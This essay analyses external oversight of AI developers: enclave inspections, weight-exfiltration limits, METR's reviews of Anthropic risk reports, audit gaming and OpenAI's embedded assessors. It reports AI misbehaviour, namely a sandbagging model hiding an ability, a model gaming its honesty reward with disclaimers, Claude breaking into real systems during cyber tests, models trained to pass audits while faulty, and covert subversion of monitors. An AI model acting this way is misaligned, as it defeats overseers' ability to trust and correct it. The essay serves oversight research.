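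Other checks prove less or take longer. Some systems record a summary of the model's activations with each answer, so that a checker can run the model again and compare the results. But Rinberg and colleagues point out that a dishonest provider could write any text, run it through the model afterwards and produce a matching summary. Zero-knowledge proofs can prove that a computer did a calculation correctly without revealing the weights, but they take hundreds to thousands of seconds per token for models on the scale of Llama 2. Even at 100 seconds per token, a 500-token answer would take about 14 hours.

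A matching fingerprint doesn't prove the model is safe or that the developer told the truth about how it trained the model. It also covers only the weights. Hurel and colleagues distinguish a model from a system, which adds things like safety filters, data sources and a user interface. A developer could switch off a filter, rewrite the standing instructions or add a steering vector without changing the fingerprint. Attestation can cover these changes, but only if the inspectors ask for a hash of the whole system.

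A fingerprint can also raise false alarms. If the developer compresses the weights to save money, or corrects one small fault, the hash will change as much as if the developer had installed another model. A match on one server also doesn't show what the others are running, so there is good reason to make spot checks as well.

### How much can leave the room

Restricting how much data can leave the inspection system helps protect the weights. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) ranks strict upload limits among the most straightforward and effective defences.

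For example, a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte. If the system lets out no more than 1 gigabyte a day, copying the model would take 1,000 days, and by then it would probably be out of date. The limit has to apply to all inspectors combined, because ten inspectors allowed 1 gigabyte a day each could together copy the model in 100 days.

Activations quickly become larger than the weights. Suppose the model has 100 layers, each producing 16,384 values per token, and stores each value in two bytes:

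100 × 16,384 × 2 = 3,276,800 bytes, or about 3.3 megabytes per token

The raw activations for a million tokens would take up about 3.3 terabytes, more than three times the size of the model. Under the same daily limit, inspectors could take away the activations for only 305 tokens, which is less than a page of text.

Overseers therefore have to analyse the activations inside the protected system and take out only the results. If they apply a lie-detecting probe to 3,000 conversations and keep one four-byte score for each, they leave with 12 kilobytes. They cannot go back to the raw data later to test a new idea unless the system stores the data.

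A volume limit does almost nothing to protect a small secret. A 100-character sentence explaining a valuable training method takes up about 100 bytes, or one ten-millionth of the daily allowance. McCann-Sayles and Verma note that even a model's size, which is a single number, can be highly sensitive.

Checking the content of outgoing data has similar limits. Rinberg and colleagues consider a 1-terabyte model whose servers send out enough data for a thief to hide the whole model in about one day's answers. Their detection method would stretch this to more than 200 days. But *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) reports that some attacks carrying only a few hundredths of a bit per token went undetected for 250 responses. At 0.03 bits per token, stealing the weights would take impractically long, but the 100-character secret would need only about 27,000 tokens.

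The developer can better protect small secrets by fixing the format of the results in advance, for example by allowing only a score from 0 to 100 for each test. This makes the inspection less informative, because the most important finding may be one that nobody anticipated when choosing the format. Limiting the computer's output also can't stop inspectors from telling someone what they learned.

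### The RUSI study

Hurel and colleagues wrote their report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. It draws on 39 experts, including staff from frontier AI companies, and on three workshops held in late 2025. The experts considered how each type of access might contribute to each type of security failure. Some of their ratings were:

| Type of access | Theft of the model | Rebuilding it from know-how | Tampering with it | Accidental exposure |
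|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending inputs and seeing outputs | Medium | Low | Not applicable | Low |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | Not applicable | High |
| Changing internals | Medium | Not applicable | High | Medium |
| Seeing training data | Not applicable | High | Medium | High |

Hurel and colleagues judged the ability to change a model's internals to be the riskiest kind of access overall. Reading the internals carries a high risk of theft but no direct risk of tampering, which supports the case for read-only oversight. The row for training data is a reason to worry about more than the weights, since a rival who learns how a developer chose and prepared its data may be able to build a similar model without stealing anything large.

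Hurel and colleagues call these expert judgements indicative and acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. Google supported the project. The project's risk categories all concern someone stealing, exposing or misusing a developer's model. Inspectors also need protection from a developer that shows them a doctored model or looks at their secret tests, but no category covers either risk.

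To prevent theft, the study recommends systems that block exports, enclaves, security screening, and reviews of what evaluators did in each session. It also recommends that access expire automatically, because an attacker may be able to use a forgotten account long after the inspection. Evaluators should ask only for the access that a particular test needs.

More broadly, Hurel and colleagues propose that everyone use the same terms for levels of access, agree on standards for granting and revoking it, and share information about security incidents. Sharing incident information may be the most valuable of these. Without a record of what has gone wrong during actual inspections, developers can cite almost any imagined threat as a reason to refuse access, and evaluators have little evidence to counter them.

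### How far the third premise holds

The third premise of the argument for read-only oversight was that a developer can let an overseer inspect a model without giving the overseer the means to change it. This is already true of the developer's own model, since none of the arrangements described here requires giving an inspector write access to it.

It is harder to be sure that inspectors can't leave with a copy of the weights and modify it. Upload limits and analysis inside a protected system make copying a whole model impractically slow, provided that someone enforces the limits properly, so the premise holds fairly well for the weights. It doesn't hold for small trade secrets, but knowing a secret doesn't let anyone change the developer's model. The risk of leaked secrets is therefore more a reason for developers to choose their inspectors carefully than an objection to the premise.

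Protecting the weights still greatly limits how deeply overseers can inspect a model. The Gemini trial protected a real secret, but testers saw only the model's answers. Testers did look inside the model in the GLM-5.1 test, where the weights were not secret. Someone still needs to test inspecting a model's internals while keeping its weights secret. Frontier models also need many chips working together, and the 2024 pilot's organisers warned that the timing of messages between chips could reveal proprietary information.

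In principle, enclaves could also let inspectors alter a test copy of the model. The approved code could fine-tune a temporary copy, test it and destroy it before anyone could remove it. Neither trial attempted this, but it would be a good next experiment because fine-tuning was what exposed the hidden ability of the sandbagging model Cedar.

Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements and code review now delay secure evaluations more than the hardware does. If an inspector had to run 20 tests, each depending on the result of the last, and each approval took 27 minutes as in the 2024 pilot, approvals alone would take nine hours. Real code would take much longer to review than the pilot's five-row test of GPT-2. Standard tests that both sides approve once and reuse would shorten the delay, and NIST is working with OpenMined on secure evaluation methods that could inform voluntary standards.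 OpenMined's *Enabling Better AI Audits with Privacy‑Enhancing Technologies* (2026) announced a proposal for a European pilot, with staff from the EU AI Office on the panel to discuss it.

For now, enclaves suit fixed tests whose questions must stay secret. Inspectors who don't yet know what they are looking for will learn more on the developer's premises, where they can change their questions as they go. But they have to rely on the developer's machines and on the developer to keep letting them in.

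## How findings change what developers do

To change what a developer does, a finding has to reach someone who will act on it. A developer may correct a fault because it agrees the fault exists, or because it expects customers, investors or lawmakers to react if it does nothing. It may also act before the next inspection, by improving its records or training its models to do better on the tests it expects. Several of these reasons can apply at once, so it is often hard to tell afterwards why a developer changed something.

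The easiest effect to trace is a developer fixing a flaw that an overseer found. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, spent three weeks inside OpenAI looking for weaknesses in the system that monitors its internal AI agents. They found several in the system as it existed up to 21 July 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected production, but METR hasn't verified this, and an overseer needs permission to return to check a repair.

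Inspection can also change what a developer does before the inspector finds anything. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases where Claude had broken into real systems during cyber tests, and disclosed three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, the company discovered that this search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged, and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic might not have looked at the missed files again if it had not been preparing to share transcripts with METR.

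Investors are a less dependable route, because market pressure helps an overseer only if the fault it found is also bad for business. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in November 2026 when METR published its estimate that the company's AI progress had roughly doubled. An investor worried about lawsuits or new laws might want Anthropic to slow down after reading the estimate, while another might see it as a reason to buy.

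### METR's reviews in the spring of 2026

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the best public record of how a frontier developer responds to outside criticism. Two of these reviews covered a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or Anthropic. METR first reviewed a version dated 11 February, then a revised version it received on 3 March. In the later review, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It considered several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments, and it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

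The other pair examined Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. The model had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%.

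Five of the 16 participants first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* records that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had in effect counted a missing answer as a no. METR learned this from Anthropic's private correspondence, and readers of the published report could not have known it.

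METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft review on 14 April. On 27 April it sent two final versions, one on the report as it stood and one that assumed Anthropic would make certain corrections. The first raised nine issues, and the second dropped two of them because METR expected Anthropic to disclose a missing answer and add the word "modest" to its description of the tools.

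Both corrections were to wording. The seven remaining issues would have needed new evidence or a better argument. For example, METR objected that an answer of "below 50%" could mean anything from no risk to nearly even odds, and that employees are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. It also objected that AI could greatly speed up research long before automating all of it. Anthropic could hardly have fixed the survey after running it, so it would be unfair to treat all seven as refusals. Still, the review made the report more accurate but did not make its case much stronger.

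The review also did not change the conclusion. METR considered the report's evidence inadequate but agreed that the risk was very low, relying on its own tests and on the absence of credible reports that the model had automated any important field. Some of this evidence existed only because the model had been on sale for months, and a review that depends on such evidence comes too late to inform the decision to release the model.

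Anthropic may have acted on METR's criticism later. By July its safety policy had a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which a company could cross without fully automating research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the threshold as progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, where AI is plausibly the cause. This threshold addresses the gap METR had pointed out. However, Anthropic was already monitoring for signs of acceleration when METR began its review, so its own staff may have wanted the change anyway.

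### The October review and the withheld examples

In October, METR published a review of a different part of Anthropic's next risk report, on misalignment in high-stakes settings. The review was fairly light and relied only on the company's internal version of the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic, as a best guess, that catastrophic risk had been low as of July. But they attributed this mostly to the models' limited abilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

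The internal version included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report could have reasoned well and still trusted the monitoring too much. METR's readers learned that the omitted examples counted against the monitoring, but they couldn't judge how strongly.

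Anthropic had the right to veto the review but didn't use it. METR made minor changes in response to the company's comments but changed none of its conclusions. Anthropic's own verdict of low risk also did not change, and METR had no reason to ask the company to withdraw it. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, could have requested an external review of the whole report but had not.

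All of these reviews found fault with Anthropic's case but accepted its main conclusion, so they don't show what Anthropic would do if METR concluded that a model was too dangerous to use.

### The November assessment

The assessment of 5 November 2026 covered the more awkward question of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and AI use.

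The main public measure METR used was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025 the index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). From this and the redacted evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the finding may not extend to messier work.

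METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. Anthropic's public statement was literally true, but "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration" (quoted in Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

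In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Cotra, who was giving her own opinion and had not seen the redacted evidence, concluded that Anthropic had now passed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. That week, Anthropic had told prospective investors only that it "may imminently meet" that threshold.

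People outside the company soon wanted to see the full report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, supported the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. In Britain, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to the company on 27 November to ask for the unredacted version.

White (2026) replied for Anthropic in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White broadly accepted METR's conclusions but refused the request, giving the same reason as for the redactions, and admitted that this made METR's work hard to verify. White also cited *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay that Anthropic's chief executive had published that week (Amodei, 2026). It proposes five principles for AI legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement,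 meaning AI that helps to build better AI. Byrne (2026) responded the same day, arguing that commercial secrecy was no reason to refuse a confidential copy, and asked for one by 11 December.

Readers could easily give the assessment too much credit for these developments. Amodei called for slower progress on 12 September, while METR was still working, so he didn't get the idea from its published findings. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic had also delayed some training, but nothing public connects the delay to METR. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) describes American AI legislation as largely stalled, though the Democrats' midterm victories may change that.

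The clearest effect was that lawmakers could now ask about an outside estimate and a company that had accepted it. They still lacked most of the evidence, and no one had ordered Anthropic to slow down.

### Where influence becomes steering

One sign that an overseer is steering a developer rather than holding it accountable is that the developer would have ignored the same evidence from an unknown academic. By that test, METR's complaint about the missing survey answer was clearly a case of accountability, because anyone with the survey responses could have confirmed the error. METR also gained nothing from the correction except a more accurate report.

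Recommending a remedy gives an overseer a little more influence. METR suggested that the survey offer an answer such as "below 1%" or let people enter any percentage, and it recommended a larger sample and more neutral wording. Anthropic could have met the underlying objection another way, perhaps by measuring researchers' output instead of surveying them. METR would have begun to steer Anthropic if it had accepted only its own solution. A developer that depends on a good review might then adopt the overseer's remedy even if the developer had a better one.

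The choice of what to measure can matter more than any recommendation. In the November assessment, METR's estimate of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmark scores. It was 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. If a law set the limit at twice the old rate, an overseer could put a developer over or under it by choosing a method, without reporting a false number or recommending anything. That technical choice, which few lawmakers would notice, would determine whether the developer had to cut back its research.

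METR avoided much of this problem by publishing the alternatives and its uncertainty. It also wasn't the only party with the measurements, since Anthropic supplied the index and the data. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. A developer that decides what an overseer may measure can also influence the overseer's findings.

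An overseer's choice of measure becomes a way to steer the developer when the choice is open to reasonable dispute, nobody else can review it, and the result automatically triggers a consequence. Removing any one of these conditions would help. For example, a legislature could fix the measure in advance, or a regulator could treat the result as evidence and hear the developer's objections before acting.

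### Bodies that investigate but can't give orders

Some public bodies have worked for decades without the power to make anyone follow their recommendations. Two US examples are the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

| | NTSB | GAO | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
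| Basis for access | Law | Law | The company's agreement |
| Duty to reply | The transport secretary must answer within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal | Agency heads must tell Congress within 180 days what they have done | None in law |
| What counts as adoption | The NTSB closes the recommendation as acceptable, including where the recipient found another good solution | GAO decides that the agency's action meets the recommendation's intent | No regular count |
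| Reported rate | About 73% to just over 80%, depending on the period and the count | About 70% to 77% in recent years | None |

These rates are high for bodies that cannot give orders, but they measure slightly different things. GAO looks at recommendations it made four years earlier, since agencies need time to act, and any still unfinished lower its rate. A rate based only on closed recommendations can be much higher. If a body has made 100 recommendations and recipients have adopted 50, rejected 12 and left 38 open, the adoption rate is 50% for all recommendations but 81% for closed ones.

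The NTSB and GAO also judge for themselves whether a recipient has done enough. They may avoid making recommendations they know recipients will refuse, which would raise the rate without making anyone safer. Agencies might also have made some of the changes anyway. The figures show that non-binding recommendations can have considerable influence, but not how much of the improvement the two bodies caused.

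The rates also don't show that the two bodies effectively control recipients, who refuse a fair number of recommendations and can give their reasons in public. The NTSB counts an accepted alternative as a success too, so a railway or airline can satisfy it without adopting its preferred remedy.

METR has a much weaker position than the NTSB, because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has, while an airline that dislikes the NTSB's questions can't end the investigation. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues partly for this reason that METR is no real check. This goes too far if a check means anything that makes misconduct harder to hide, because METR did reveal that the August report understated the acceleration.

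### Auditing that reshapes the audited

High adoption rates could also hide a subtler problem. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power studied the rapid spread of auditing through British public life in the 1980s and 1990s. Auditors could rarely judge whether a hospital treated its patients well or a university taught well, so they checked the organisation's systems of control and the records those systems produced. Organisations then had to make themselves auditable by building systems and keeping records that auditors knew how to check.

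Power described two ways this goes wrong. In what he called decoupling, a few staff produce the paperwork that satisfies the auditor while everyone else works as before. In colonisation, staff organise their work around the auditor's measures and neglect whatever isn't measured. He also observed that after an audit fails, people usually demand more auditing and seldom question whether auditing works. Many of his examples came from British public services, so his account is more useful for suggesting what to look for than for predicting what AI companies will do.

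A company could write a careful risk report that has little effect on how its researchers train models, which would be decoupling. It could also move its safety staff from strange, hard-to-measure problems to whatever the next evaluator is going to score. Preparing for an evaluation is good when it helps the company find faults, as Anthropic's search of its transcripts did, rather than only helping it look as if it has none.

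AI adds a possibility that Power didn't have to consider, because a developer can train the thing under audit directly on the audit. Suppose that 20% of models have a hidden fault, and that an auditor's test catches 90% of those and wrongly fails 5% of sound models. The chance that a model is faulty although it passed at the first attempt is

(0.2 × 0.1) ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 2.6%

Now suppose the developer retrains every model that fails until it passes. Half the time this removes the fault, and half the time it only teaches the model to pass the test. Every model eventually passes, and the share with a fault is

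0.2 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 11%

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why training models to pass a test is both tempting and dangerous. Retraining nearly halved the number of faulty models. But a model that passes is now more than four times as likely to be faulty as the auditor would calculate from the test's original accuracy, and the test now misses the most persistent faults. Mythos Preview showed a mild version of this problem when it added excessive disclaimers to earn its honesty reward.

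### Hidden tests and bans on training against them

The obvious solution is to keep the test secret. In the same example, if the auditor gives all the retrained models a new, equally accurate test that they haven't learned to evade, about 1.3% of the models that pass will be faulty. Auditors could keep the test questions from the developer by using sealed computing environments like those in which Google DeepMind let outsiders test Gemini.

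Testing a model on new, secret questions works only if its evasion is specific to the old test. A model that has learned to recognise tests in general may behave well on the new one too. Secrecy also becomes less effective once a developer learns why its model failed, because it can write similar questions and train on them. And a developer can't challenge a standard it isn't allowed to know. Auditors should therefore publish what they are testing for and how they score it, and keep only the questions themselves secret. Someone else should be able to check confidentially that the questions match the published standard.

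Regulators or contracts could also forbid developers to train against an audit. Inspectors could enforce the ban by reading the training records, though they could easily miss a practice task that imitates the audit without copying it.

A total ban on training on audit findings would be a mistake, because developers need to correct the faults that auditors find. If a model helps with a bioweapon when asked in French, its developer should be free to train it not to. A better rule would let the developer train on the failures the auditor reports, but not on a second set of questions that the auditor reserves to check the repair. If the score improves on the reported failures but not on the reserved questions, the developer has probably trained the model to handle the reported cases without fixing the broader fault. The auditor has to replace the reserved questions after each use, which costs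 money, and should limit retries, because a developer that can try a hundred versions can learn something even from pass-or-fail results.

The developer should also record how many versions failed before one passed. A model that passed on the first attempt and one that passed on the thirtieth may have the same score, but an overseer should trust them differently.

### Findings that nobody acts on

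Worries about steering can seem remote when developers or governments ignore the findings. After two trains collided in Darien, Connecticut, in 1969, the NTSB recommended automatic controls that could stop a train when its driver failed to. It kept repeating the recommendation, but railways largely resisted because of the cost. Congress did not require the technology until 2008, after a collision in Chatsworth, California, killed 25 people, and the railways finished installing it at the end of 2020.

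Lawmakers who cannot legally compel answers may do no better. In August 2026, dozens of members of Congress sent a letter asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent security lapses. Both companies replied, but Rep. Greg Casar complained in *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026) that neither had provided the transparency the letter demanded, and he asked again.

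At present, findings seem to have too little influence on developers more often than too much. Anthropic quickly corrected the wording of a survey result, but six months later METR was still describing the company's evidence on a different risk as far from adequate. There is no public case of METR forcing Anthropic to make a major decision against Anthropic's own judgement. That could change if a law attached a heavy penalty to METR's conclusions, so limits on METR's influence are worth designing now, provided they don't make findings even easier to ignore.

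### Facts without remedies

One such limit would be to let overseers report facts but not recommend remedies. An overseer might report that a monitor missed 30 of 100 planted attacks, and the developer would decide whether to retrain the monitor, add human reviewers or restrict the agents. The overseer would then never have to judge a remedy it had designed.

The rule protects less than it appears to, because an overseer that wanted to influence the developer could obey it and do so mostly through measurement. The overseer still decides which attacks to plant and whether to describe 30 misses as a serious failure. Some findings, such as a filter being switched off, also leave only one plausible remedy.

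Reporting a problem without recommending a remedy also has drawbacks. METR's most useful comments on the staff survey were its suggestions for a better one. Outsiders can also check whether a recommendation was adopted, which is how we know that agencies adopt about three-quarters of GAO's. It would be much harder to count how often agencies responded adequately to findings that came without recommendations.

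Overseers should probably be free to recommend remedies, as long as they report the facts separately and accept any other solution that works. The developer should have to answer each recommendation in writing and explain any refusal, as the transport secretary does with the NTSB's. METR's spring reviews already separated the recommendations from the list of faults, but Anthropic had no legal duty to answer either.

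## Bargaining over access, scope and publication

METR could criticise Anthropic's risk reports because Anthropic had agreed to let it read them. Private evaluators generally have no legal right to enter a developer's offices or see its records, so they have to negotiate what they will see, whom they can talk to and what they can publish. Developers can narrow or end this access, and evaluators can publish criticism or refuse to take part in arrangements they consider too weak. A refusal is awkward for a developer that wants to tell customers and lawmakers that outsiders have checked its work.

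Until recently, developers' agreements with assessors gave the developers most of the control. Contract excerpts that OpenAI released in November 2025 required assessors to get its written approval before publishing their work. Outputs from unreleased models and the terms of the agreement were confidential, so an assessor might not have been free to tell readers what it had agreed to leave out. METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol was still subject to OpenAI's review and approval.

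### The October dispute over publication

Anthropic and OpenAI both pledged editorial independence to evaluators in September 2026. A month later, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cited two people familiar with the negotiations who said that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that embedded staff might take trade secrets to rivals. The two sides had discussed having company employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

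Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before already chose their own methods, findings and publications. Newer partners need its approval to publish until they are more familiar with its models. OpenAI denied wanting a veto over entire reports. It told Reuters that it normally removes confidential details and that evaluators are free to disclose any large cuts.

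The account relies on unnamed sources, who may have had a stake in the talks, but Anthropic's reply confirms part of it. Anthropic's policy gives it the most control over the evaluators least able to resist. If Anthropic blocked a METR report, METR could complain and journalists would listen, but a small firm on its first contract has less of a reputation to protect it and more to lose.

The proposed safeguards against leaks would also have drawbacks. Employees may be less candid with an evaluator when a colleague is watching. Barring evaluators from working at two companies at once would limit their ability to compare developers, which Apollo Research regards as one of an outsider's main advantages. Someone with experience of such dealings told Reuters that information a company considers crucial intellectual property can also be what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. Anthropic's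 redactions to METR's November assessment were an example of this.

### OpenAI's November pilot

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with the outside organisations Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit lab that studies AI behaviour and builds tools for doing so. Goodfire is a company that specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

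| Assessor | Subject | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, including unreleased ones; relevant training data; test results; records of changes to training; monitoring systems and what they flagged; some researchers |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second assessment, agreed only provisionally, would cover monitoring | Relevant checkpoints from that run; transcripts of training and tests; monitoring records |
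| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect problems such as deception | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; raw chains of thought; selected tests; many transcripts; safety documents |
| Goodfire | Monitoring, debugging and aligning training runs | Model internals, which it analyses with its own software |

Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives a score for each one. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen run and change its experiments as it goes. This freedom is valuable because METR can investigate something strange without asking OpenAI to approve a new question, though it can't pursue the problem in a different run.

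Apollo's team of six has four months to examine four claims from OpenAI's announcement, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The claims concern subversion, which means a model undermining the mechanisms meant to align or control it or its successors. They are that training did not encourage it, that demanding tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that it could be detected from a model's reasoning. These claims are ambitious. To support the third, for example, Apollo would need to know how thoroughly OpenAI records what its internal agents do, as well as what is in the records.

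Transluce's assessment is shorter, at six weeks from early December. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms in unusual detail. OpenAI provides computing power, devices and desks but pays Transluce nothing. Transluce can send only staff OpenAI approves, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the assessment, but OpenAI decides whether to give it. The final report will list what Transluce asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

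If Transluce and OpenAI disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, part of the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. Transluce can also approach the committee directly, and the committee will receive the report without redactions. This is better than leaving the dispute with the team under assessment, but the committee is part of OpenAI's governance, so it isn't an outside arbiter.

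### Redactions, attestations and unreleased models

Transluce has editorial control of its report, with two restrictions. OpenAI can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The second restriction is more troubling because developers' most capable models are often internal. If Transluce found a serious fault in such a model, it could tell the committee but couldn't include the finding in its public report.

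Apollo has somewhat different terms. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but can't demand a cut simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions and the reader's ability to assess them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these "meta-transparency" rights and treats them as essential to the pilot. They are better than the 2025 contract terms, which made the agreement itself confidential. Readers can now learn that evidence is missing, but they still can't judge whether it would have been convincing.

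Apollo also can't publish information from a conversation with an employee unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI confirms it in a formal attestation. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a week in August. If the logs show the gap, Apollo can report it. If there are no logs for that week, Apollo has to ask OpenAI to confirm what happened. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can disclose that and explain how it limits the assessment.

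The rule has a reasonable basis, since employees can be wrong about work they saw only part of, and a published rumour could harm the company. But it gives OpenAI the most control over evidence that isn't in its records, which often only employees can provide. A better rule would let Apollo publish an unconfirmed account, along with OpenAI's denial, if two employees gave it separately.

### The critics and OpenAI's reply

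Several AI safety researchers thought the pilot fell far short of the "employee-like access" that Altman had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors' scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. Apollo can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved beforehand. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. None of the assessors can read the messages that OpenAI's employees send one another on Slack.

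Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, replied that the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list. It also said that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

Von Arx is right that interviews matter, because an outsider often doesn't know which records to request until someone mentions a problem. Access to Slack is a harder case because old messages, which would be excellent evidence of what staff knew, also contain personal matters and commercial plans that no safety assessor needs. A reasonable compromise would let assessors search the channels about training, monitoring and incidents.

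Transluce said that its access was not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors and pointed out that nobody had forced OpenAI to do this. He thought the pilot plausibly met OpenAI's commitments under the White House accord, but saw it as a retreat from Altman's earlier, much stronger pledge.

By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were publicly disputing what they had agreed to. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the assessment's full scope as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Mark Chen called this a mischaracterisation of the initial access OpenAI had intended to give, and described Meinke's post as an "attempt to influence decision making while discussions are still on-going". In a memo, Nightingale judged that the access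 offered was insufficient to assess Apollo's four claims.

The talks are continuing, so the final scope may be wider. But if Meinke's description is accurate, Nightingale must be right about at least one of the claims, because nobody can tell from part of one model's training whether any model has attempted subversion during internal use. The dispute was predictable from the announcement, which promised access to "selected" models and "relevant" data without settling who would select them.

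### Goodfire and the boundary with development

Unlike the other three, Goodfire will produce work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use it to make safety improvements, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined.

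The work may be very useful. If Goodfire finds the part of a training run that is teaching a model to deceive, OpenAI can correct it immediately, whereas a public report might arrive months later. But accountability requires someone who can question the developer and judge its answers. If OpenAI ignored Goodfire's advice, the public might never find out, and Goodfire would be a consultant with unusually good access to the model.

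Goodfire could also influence the next model without write access. Its researchers might find a pattern in the model's activations and recommend that OpenAI change the scoring rules to discourage it. OpenAI would make the change itself, and might do so every time Goodfire recommended one. This would be a problem if Goodfire used its position to impose its own preferences, but good technical advice also influences the next model, and there is nothing wrong with a developer taking it.

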